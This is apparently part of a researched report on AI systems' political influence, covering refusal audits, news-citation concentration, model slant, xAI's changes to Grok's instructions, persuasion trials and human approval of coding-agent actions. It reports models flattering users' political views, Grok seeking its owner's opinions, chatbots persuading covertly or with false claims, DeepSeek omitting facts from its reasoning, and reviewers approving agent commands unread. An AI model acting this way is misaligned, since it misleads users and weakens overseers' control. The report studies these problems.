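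An audit that counts only refusals can miss information that a system leaves out of its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error message or an empty reply. But the final answers often left out information that had appeared in the reasoning DeepSeek displays before answering.

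An AI system can also refuse requests at similar rates in two languages but differ in which topics it refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several systems from July to September 2025 and reports that DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of the time in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. The English refusals were more often about free speech and liberalism in China, while the Chinese refusals were more often about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

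### Which news owners get cited

The largest audit of sources covers 9,761 news outlets with known owners. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, identified the owners using Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and added estimates of each website's traffic. They calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of news traffic in the 77 countries where they could identify at least five owners.

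In the 42 countries with the best data, the median HHI by owner is 1,715, equivalent to about 5.8 owners of equal size. The number of owners alone can be misleading. The UK has 215 identified owners and Türkiye has 26, but the UK's HHI is higher (1,877 against 1,360) because the BBC has 40 per cent of the traffic, which contributes 1,600 points.

Carragher and Carley took their citation counts from Ahrefs, which sells data on web searches. Ahrefs puts questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes to five AI systems and records which websites the answers cite. Carragher and Carley divided the HHI of these citations by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets, so a ratio above 1 means that citations are more concentrated than traffic.

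| System | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries with a ratio above 1, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

The ratios are medians across countries. In a country with an owner HHI of 1,715, a ratio of 1.34 would mean a citation HHI of about 2,300. That is equivalent to 4.4 owners with equal shares instead of 5.8.

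Popularity only partly explains which outlets the systems cite. The most-cited outlet is also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries, and the systems' rankings of outlets resemble each other more than they resemble the traffic ranking. The typical correlation between one system's ranking and traffic is 0.51. If traffic were the only thing two systems had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, but they correlate at 0.65. The systems may share a preference for certain kinds of website, or draw on similar search results. Either way, if one system rarely cites a publisher, the others probably rarely cite it too.

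In Carragher and Carley's figures, concentration appears to vary more by country than by assistant. Countries range from more than ten effective owners to fewer than three, a more than threefold difference, whereas the highest ratio by owner is about 1.6 times the lowest. They nevertheless suggest that a reader's choice of assistant may matter more for concentration than the country the reader lives in.

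High citation concentration also differs from developer power, because the outlets that gain citations belong to other companies. The developer's power is its ability to change which outlets gain them, and a single round of citation counts doesn't show whether it has ever used that ability on purpose.

### State-controlled media and the language of the question

The Ahrefs questions are mostly in English, and none of the five systems favoured state-controlled outlets when answering them. Carragher and Carley therefore examined Search Arena, a collection of questions that people had asked AI search tools, about 40 per cent of which were not in English. Among answers in a country's own language, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same traffic.

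The gap between state and commercial outlets arises because the systems cite large commercial outlets less than their traffic would suggest, not because they cite state media far more than theirs would. At the average rate in the study, state outlets with 20 per cent of a country's news traffic would receive about 20 per cent of the citations, while commercial outlets of the same size would receive only about 12 per cent.

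Russia and China account for 1,726 of the 2,961 citations in this test. Chinese state media received 1.37 times the citations that their traffic predicted, while Russian state media received 0.78 times. In Ukraine, a single citation of a state outlet was 87 times the expected number because such outlets have almost no traffic there. When Carragher and Carley weighted the ten countries with enough data equally, state media received more citations than their traffic predicted in seven and fewer in three, a split that could easily be due to chance.

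The language of the question still seems to matter. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of citations when people asked in the country's own language and 6 per cent when they asked in English. Questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did, and the figure for Chinese was 2.5. But people asked their own questions, so the subjects may have differed too. Someone writing in Russian may be asking about a local election that only Russian outlets covered, while someone writing in English may be asking about the war in Ukraine. Researchers would have to ask the same questions in each language to separate the effect of language from that of subject.

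### If all search traffic followed AI Overviews

On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley estimate that the merger raises the concentration of US news traffic by 9.9 per cent. They then suppose that all visits from ordinary search pass through Google AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, and that readers visit outlets in proportion to how often the summaries cite them. In that scenario, concentration would rise by 33.3 per cent, about 3.4 times as much as from the merger.

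A small example shows how much the word "all" matters. Suppose three owners have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a country's news traffic, each gets 40 per cent of its visits from search, and they receive 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the citations in AI summaries.

| Search visits that follow the citations | Owners' shares of traffic | HHI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 | |
| A quarter | 52, 29, 19 | 3,906 | 3% |
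| All | 58, 26, 16 | 4,296 | 13% |

The 33.3 per cent figure is a high-end scenario, not a forecast. Google doesn't show an AI summary for every search, and few readers click the links in the summaries. The calculation also assumes that AI summaries have a negligible effect on news traffic now, so it could count some changes that have already happened. Carragher and Carley say they would need data over time to find out whether traffic follows citations.

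A US regulator can review a merger before it happens, but no media regulator reviews changes to how an AI system selects its sources, even though such a change could in principle affect concentration just as much.

### Limits of the citation data

Ahrefs doesn't publish its set of questions, so outsiders can't check how many are about news or repeat the test exactly. The set also leans towards English and the United States. English-language outlets make up 27 per cent of the websites and receive 40 per cent of the traffic, but get 62 per cent of the citations.

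Only 1,653 of the 4,584 news websites that the AI systems cited have a known owner, so the ratios by owner rest on about 54 countries. Countries with poorer data also tend to look more concentrated, because the calculation leaves out traffic to websites without a known owner, many of them small. Carragher and Carley checked a sample of 200 websites by hand and found that a quarter weren't news outlets, but magazines or sports sites, for example.

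Citing only a few sources per answer may also raise concentration, even if the system doesn't favour large owners. Suppose two outlets have 60 and 40 per cent of the readers on every subject. If each answer cites only the more popular outlet, that outlet gets every citation, and the HHI is 10,000 instead of 5,200. The ratio is 1.92, close to Gemini's. A fairer test would compare AI citations with the first few links from an ordinary search engine for the same questions.

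### Slant and refusal in six systems

Timoneda studied the content of answers, rather than their citations, in 7,500 scripted conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In most conversations, a simulated user first revealed a randomly assigned political view through small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. In the rest, the user revealed nothing beforehand. The study included 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and political view.

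Two of the six AI models under test also scored the answers, so Timoneda recalculated the results using each of these two models' scores alone and reached the same conclusions. A human coder scored 700 of the answers on the same scale of 0 to 10, and 78 per cent of those scores were within one point of the models' scores.

Positions on abortion were scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 per cent of its answers, and those positions averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude took one in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 seldom took a position, but those it took averaged 4.1 for strongly liberal users and 0.1 for strongly conservative ones.

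Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either. Many readers would call that a balanced answer, so Gemma's 100 per cent refusal rate doesn't mean users learned nothing about abortion. The definition does expose a weakness in average scores, because a system that gives liberals an 8 and conservatives a 2 has the same average as one that never takes sides and always scores 5.

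All six systems adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, which shows they could agree with users, though they did so less on some political questions. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems barely changed their answers. Gemma took a position in only about half its answers to sceptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing to 6.8 for strong sceptics.

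Even an audit that gives the system no information about the user may not reveal the system's default position. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three sets of questions, but that their answers changed with who seemed to be asking. The shift towards conservative askers was eight times as large as the shift in the other direction. A model may therefore lean left in an ordinary audit partly because the questions resemble those of a left-leaning researcher. In Timoneda's figures for GPT-5.5, the two shifts are much closer in size. The model's average for users who had revealed nothing was 6.8, about 1.6 points below its average for strong liberals and 2 points above its average for strong conservatives.

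Counts of political refusals also need a comparison, because a cautious model may refuse requests on many subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a test that compares how often four Chinese and four American models refuse political requests with how often they refuse equally harmful requests unrelated to politics. If the Chinese models refused 50 per cent of the political requests and 30 per cent of the others, and the American models refused 35 and 30 per cent, the specifically political gap would be (50 − 30) − (35 − 30) = 15 percentage points. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models Chinese, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 70.

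### The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Audits like these seldom show why a system behaves as it does. But in 2025, the public learned an unusual amount about Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on his social network, X. Grok works from a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before a conversation. A developer can change these instructions within minutes, without retraining the model.

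In February, users discovered that a new instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an employee who used to work at OpenAI. On 14 May, another change made Grok talk about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish its system prompts from then on, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

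Some of the later changes followed complaints from Musk. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reports that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

The New York Times tested the instructions more systematically, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* recounts. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias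 and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

This replay is close to the comparison Dahl wanted between what happens when an actor acts and when it doesn't. If the model stays the same and only the instructions change, any difference beyond chance comes from the instructions. Musk had also said beforehand what he wanted. The replay and his statement together are good evidence that xAI deliberately changed what Grok told its users, but not that the users changed their minds. xAI's control was imprecise, since a third of the answers moved left.

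The Times result also limits what Timoneda's audit can show about Grok on X, because Timoneda used xAI's interface for software developers, where Grok's instructions may differ from those on X.

### Separating deliberate control from side effects

A deliberate instruction can have unintended effects. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. In its apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, the company blamed outdated code that for 16 hours had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X.

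The software developer Simon Willison (2025) checked this explanation against the system prompts that xAI had published. One of the instructions xAI blamed, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", didn't appear in the published history. xAI had promised to publish its prompts less than two months earlier. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

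Even a complete record might not have explained Grok 4's behaviour that same month. When people asked it about subjects like Israel and abortion, the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that its system prompt didn't tell it to do this. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, looked for what its maker had said. On 15 July, Willison reported that xAI had added an instruction to answer from independent analysis instead. If xAI's account is right, the searches began as a side effect of training. They would have become a form of deliberate control if the company had known about them and kept them because it liked the results.

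The same uncertainty applies to changes between models. Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The positions Grok 3 gave on abortion matched the views of both liberal and conservative users, depending on the answer, while those Grok 4.3 gave matched only conservatives' views. The averages hardly differ, at 5.10 and 4.72, when refusals are scored as 5. The change fits Musk's public statements, but Timoneda says an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended it. Claude's tendency to answer conservatives more often is even harder to read as deliberate policy, because Anthropic says it wants its models to treat both sides evenly.

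A log of instruction changes could settle several of these questions if each entry recorded:

1. the exact wording before and after the change
2. the time it took effect, and in which products and countries
3. who asked for it, who approved it and why
4. which version of the model was running.

Researchers could then run the system with the old and new instructions and measure how its answers differ. They could also check whether a change described as "unauthorised" had bypassed the people in charge, and whether it followed a complaint from an owner or a government. The log would be more trustworthy if an independent auditor could compare it with the instructions actually in use.

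Few companies publish even the wording of their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts for several Grok products but found none for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Researchers may still be able to detect a hidden change to a prompt from the model's answers alone. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested one such method on Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that it works on prompts of realistic length. The method cannot show who ordered a change.

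An instruction log would also miss anything a model had learned in training. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites research that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights, the numbers that training produces. The censorship therefore remains when somebody else runs the model without DeepSeek's instructions. The paper also describes a study by Pan and Xu, who compared nine models on 145 political questions and attributed the Chinese models' greater censorship to government regulation. If they are right, the developers carry out the censorship, but the state holds most of the power behind it.

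To trace effects like these, researchers would need records of the training data, the guidelines for the people who rate answers, and any legal demands on the company. They would also need access to old models. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because he had saved conversations with the first version, which nobody outside xAI can query anymore.

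## Experiments on how AI answers change opinions and behaviour

A chatbot gives its developer power over users only if it changes what they think or do, however strong its slant and however many users it has. Comparing users with non-users can't show whether it does, because people may pick a chatbot that already agrees with them. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random. The groups should be alike at the start, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the chatbot. The comparison group also gives an estimate of Dahl's p₂, the probability that people would have responded the same way anyway.

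### Conversations designed to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

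The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
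| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have said in their place, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI models' lead. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models reply as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

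At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which conversation partners were making things up. Users' scepticism therefore offers little protection against false claims, and protection depends heavily on how carefully the developer or deployer checks what the model says.

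All these models were instructed to persuade. The instructions drew on an earlier trial led by Hackenburg, published in *Science* in 2025, which found that supplying information was the most effective strategy. Another 2025 trial, in *Nature*, found that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences. Results like these show what a campaign or developer could achieve by telling a model to take a side, which is different from what happens in an ordinary chat.

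The remaining experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion later faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the policy experiments rated the proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up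 in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier follow-ups, which stopped after one or two months.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. A computer assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, without revealing the slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final one.

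| Average change in share of budget | Democrats with the conservative assistant | Republicans with the liberal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the assistant's politics and away from their own party's. Democrats' cuts to education and Republicans' cuts to public safety were clearly different from the changes made with the neutral assistant, but some of the other changes were not. Participants who noticed the slant were no less affected by it. Fisher and colleagues measured everything immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether participants would have made the same choices a week later.

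The researchers had deliberately slanted these assistants. Two studies disagree about whether the milder slant that audits find in ordinary models also influences people.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 points towards the position the model had expressed in earlier tests. But in some of these conversations, the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those instructions moved opinions by more than 10 points compared with the other conversations. Without them, the researchers found no effect, and their data ruled out even the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter.

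Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, did find an effect without such instructions. When Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected candidates for president, 695 registered US voters discussed the candidates' policies with one of three AI models, while another 240 wrote down their own thoughts. The models tended to favour Biden. Depending on the model, support for him rose by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points more among people who had talked to a model than among those who had written down their thoughts.

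In the same study, Biden's lead among participants who talked to a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The average change, though less dramatic, is a better guide to how far opinions moved. Participants had divided 100 points between the candidates, and anyone who gave Biden more than 50 counted as his voter, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 would have added a whole vote to his lead.

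Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Potter and colleagues used older models and asked about candidates, not policies. Their comparison group also had no conversation with an AI model, so part of the effect could come from discussing politics with one at all. On this evidence, a slant that a model picked up in training has a small effect at most, while instructing a model to take a side can have a large one.

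The clearest evidence on choices comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to receive afterwards. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified what was promoted |
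|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second and third rows use the same kind of chatbot, so the instruction to persuade accounts for the difference between them. In Dahl's terms, the instruction's M was 0.612 − 0.268, or about 0.34. Concealing the persuasion made the chatbot less persuasive but roughly halved how often people detected it. The effect also largely persisted after the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, as the share of people who preferred the book they had chosen to a dollar in cash fell by only about 5 percentage points. However, choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and people may defend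 their political views more firmly than their taste in novels.

### AI Overviews and visits to publishers

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) studied Google's search summaries using a browser extension that 1,065 American desktop users installed for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the remaining results up. Another group saw Google as usual. A third group went straight to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many of its members dropped out or evaded the extension that the results for this group are only exploratory.

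| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary links per search, where Google had a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click, where Google had a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ordinary links per search, where Google had no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row serves as a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small difference between the groups there could easily be chance. Where Google did have a summary, showing it reduced clicks by about 38 per cent. Agarwal and Sen later gave a revised figure of 39.8 per cent.

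The loss across all searches is smaller, because Google had a summary for only about 42 per cent of them. The average is 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525 clicks per search with summaries and 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622 without them, a fall of about 16 per cent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which publishers reported a median fall of 10 per cent in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. That loss is similar in size, but such a survey can't separate the effect of summaries from other causes.

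The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. Hiding summaries that appeared lower down made no difference. This is a good reason to test whether moving summaries down the page would restore the clicks, but it doesn't prove that it would, because Google may place summaries differently for different kinds of question.

Links inside the summaries produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks. People therefore now behave very differently from the readers in Carragher and Carley's scenario, who visit news outlets in proportion to how often the summaries cite them.

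*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that publishers lost traffic overall after blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because publishers chose whether and when to block. If the finding is right, the lost traffic is part of what Harsanyi called the cost of refusing.

The effect of a conversation on someone's opinion may fade within months, but Google can show a summary again with the next search, so the summary's influence doesn't depend on people remembering it.

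### From users to a whole electorate

A rough formula connects the persuasion trials to an election:

Population shift = r × s × k × (1 − o)

Here r is the share of voters who use the system, s is the average shift among them, k is the fraction of the shift that lasts until the vote, and o is the fraction that rival sources cancel out. Suppose 30 per cent of voters use a system that shifts them by an average of 3 points, and the whole shift lasts until the vote with none of it cancelled out. The average shift across all voters is then 0.30 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 points.

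The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who use the system | 10%: 0.3 points | 60%: 1.8 points |
| Immediate shift among users | None: 0 points | 13 points: 3.9 points |
| Fraction that lasts | 14%: 0.13 points | All: 0.9 points |
| Fraction that rivals offset | All: 0 points | None: 0.9 points |

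The 10 per cent is the Reuters Institute's figure for weekly use of all chatbots for news, so it is too high for any single system. The 60 per cent is a deliberately high guess. The lowest shift comes from Aldahoul and colleagues' conversations without one-sided instructions, and the highest comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive models. The 14 per cent also comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

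The immediate shift matters most because it can move the result from 0 to 3.9 points. Its size depends heavily on whether someone has told the model to take a side, so what a developer instructs its model to do matters more than a moderate rise in its number of users.

A 13-point shift among 30 per cent of voters would move the average across all voters by 3.9 points if they voted straight after the conversation, but by only about 0.5 points if they voted many months later. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

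Rival systems can also change the overall effect considerably. If another 20 per cent of voters used a system that pushed them 3 points the other way, the net movement would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 points. If the leading systems all leaned in the same direction, their effects would add up.

The formula also treats a point of opinion as a point of the vote, which can be badly wrong. If every user's support for a policy or candidate drops from 70 to 67 out of 100, nobody may vote differently. But if 3 per cent of users switch from one candidate to the other, the share of the candidate they leave falls by 0.9 percentage points and the gap between the two changes by 1.8. The trials of policy opinions don't show which of these would happen. At least for models instructed to persuade, though, they make it hard to defend the assumption behind the lowest version of Prat's index, which is that chatbots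 can't move voters at all.

### Paid participants and users who could leave

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and acknowledge that it would be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a political conversation without payment. Voters at home can stop after one reply, so the 13-point effect is probably larger than casual use would produce, perhaps much larger.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment is much less open to this objection. They paid people to keep the extension installed, but participants searched for whatever they liked on their own computers. More than 95 per cent of those in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have adjusted their behaviour to please the researchers. However, the experiment measured clicks, and it doesn't show that anyone's opinions changed.

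The closest field evidence on opinions concerns people, not AI. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a trial during the 2024 US elections in which participants followed particular creators online. One group moved to the left on policy even though its members didn't regard the creators' content as political. Viewing histories, donations and official turnout records supported the survey answers. Such influence can evidently work outside a laboratory, but following a creator for months is quite different from asking a chatbot a question.

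Another objection is that real users can choose a different system, while participants in an experiment have to use the one they get. Suppose half of the 30 per cent in the example dislike the system's politics and leave, and that those who stay mostly agree with it already, so it moves them by only 1 point. The population shift then falls from 0.9 points to 0.15. Potter and colleagues found something similar among existing Biden supporters, whose average support for him didn't change.

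Whether people leave probably depends on whether they notice a change. Many of the people Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode uninstalled the extension or found ways round it, whereas hiding the summaries drove few people away. In the e-book trial, fewer than 15 per cent of people noticed any bias when the chatbot concealed its aim. Competition therefore seems to protect people better against obvious changes than against subtle ones.

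Warnings might make a subtle slant easier to resist. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that an AI persuaded Americans less if they were first told it might lean towards one side. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning also helped. But labels had no clear effect on the choice of books, and noticing the slant didn't protect Fisher and colleagues' participants. A specific warning is also possible only if someone outside the company has discovered the slant.

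### What experiments leave out

In the trials of persuasion and hidden slant, the researchers decided what the model would argue for or promote. The trials therefore measured what a company could do with such a model, not what any company has done. V-Dem's partner survey similarly distinguishes between what governments can do and what they actually do.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, because developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. That is a reason to monitor those decisions, but a persuasion trial provides no evidence that a developer has made one in order to influence voters. This matters because, if Potter and colleagues are right, three companies' models moved voters towards Biden without anyone asking them to.

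Google's case differs a little because Google chooses to show the summaries. It may want people to stay on its own pages, or the lost visits may be a side effect of answering questions quickly. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on adverts or on Google's other features, although they measured those clicks less precisely. These results don't support the idea that Google gains from the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen also say their experiment doesn't establish a breach of competition law.

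The New York Times's test of Grok provided evidence of intention but not of any effect on readers. With access to the same model, researchers could randomly assign people to use Grok with its instructions from before or after one of the updates, then ask for their views immediately and again several months later. A lasting shift in their views in the direction Musk had asked for would be evidence of both the intention and the effect.

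## Usage records of decisions handed to AI systems

Experiments show how people respond to an AI system that researchers have set up, while developers' records of ordinary use can show how often people let a system decide something for them. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, to repair a payment page. The log can show that the agent proposed 40 changes, that the engineer approved 38 of them without edits, and that he spent about two seconds on each, none of which his customers can see from the finished page.

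Outsiders can see some of the work handed to AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. But a commit doesn't show whether a person read the changes before accepting them.

Even a complete log can't show Dahl's p₂, which here is the probability that the engineer would have made the same change without the agent. If he would have written the same 38 changes himself, the agent saved him time but altered none of his decisions.

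### What 980 approvals out of 1,000 can mean

Suppose people accept 980 of an AI system's 1,000 proposals. The proposals may be very good, or the people may have stopped reading them. The share they reject is:

R = qc + (1 − q)f

Here q is the share of proposals that are faulty, c is the share of faulty proposals that people reject, and f is the share of good proposals that they reject. R is 2 per cent in the log, but very different values of q, c and f can produce that figure.

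| | Faulty proposals | Faulty ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 20 | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Unread approval | 200 | 4 | 16 | 980 |

In the second row, people reject one proposal in 50 without looking at it. A researcher could tell them apart from the careful reviewers by adding 50 proposals known to be faulty. The careful reviewers would reject all 50, and the others would reject about one.

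*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of whether people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

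If the people reviewing the 1,000 proposals were equally inattentive and never rejected a good one, their 20 rejections would imply about 147 faulty proposals (20 / 0.136), of which they would have let 127 through. If they instead rejected 1 per cent of the good proposals, there would be about 79 faulty ones, of which they would have let 69 through. Estimating the damage therefore also requires checking how many rejections were mistakes.

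The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a company's database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a poor result for human reviewers, because it was about to replace most of their approvals with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands.

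Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. If both figures cover the same kinds of prompt, the rejection rate has more than halved, from 7 to 3 per cent. The drop could equally be due to better proposals or less careful users. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Counting only permission prompts would therefore miss the stage at which users most often overrule the system.

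The same difficulty applies to a law that forbids relying solely on automated decisions, such as California's new rule on dismissing workers. A manager who approves every proposed dismissal without reading it might technically comply, and an approval log alone wouldn't show that he hadn't read the proposals.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier designed by Anthropic approves or blocks each action, and users who want to decide for themselves have to change the setting. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to switch auto mode on at first. Anthropic could therefore estimate Dahl's M for the new default by comparing the share of people in each group who used auto mode, although the groups also differ in other ways.

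The change also means that human approval rates on these plans from August onwards can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The later rates come mainly from users who chose to keep the prompts, and these users are probably more cautious than those who didn't.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that other companies use through Anthropic's API. The longest stretches Claude Code worked before stopping, those longer than 99.9 per cent of the rest, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.

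New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, so experienced users seem to have replaced one kind of supervision with another. Measuring only the fall in approvals would exaggerate how much control they had given up.

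The study compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session. The average would then rise even if no individual changed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the study, also notes that Claude Code's settings at the time required approval of each action, so some of the increase may reflect users adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had.

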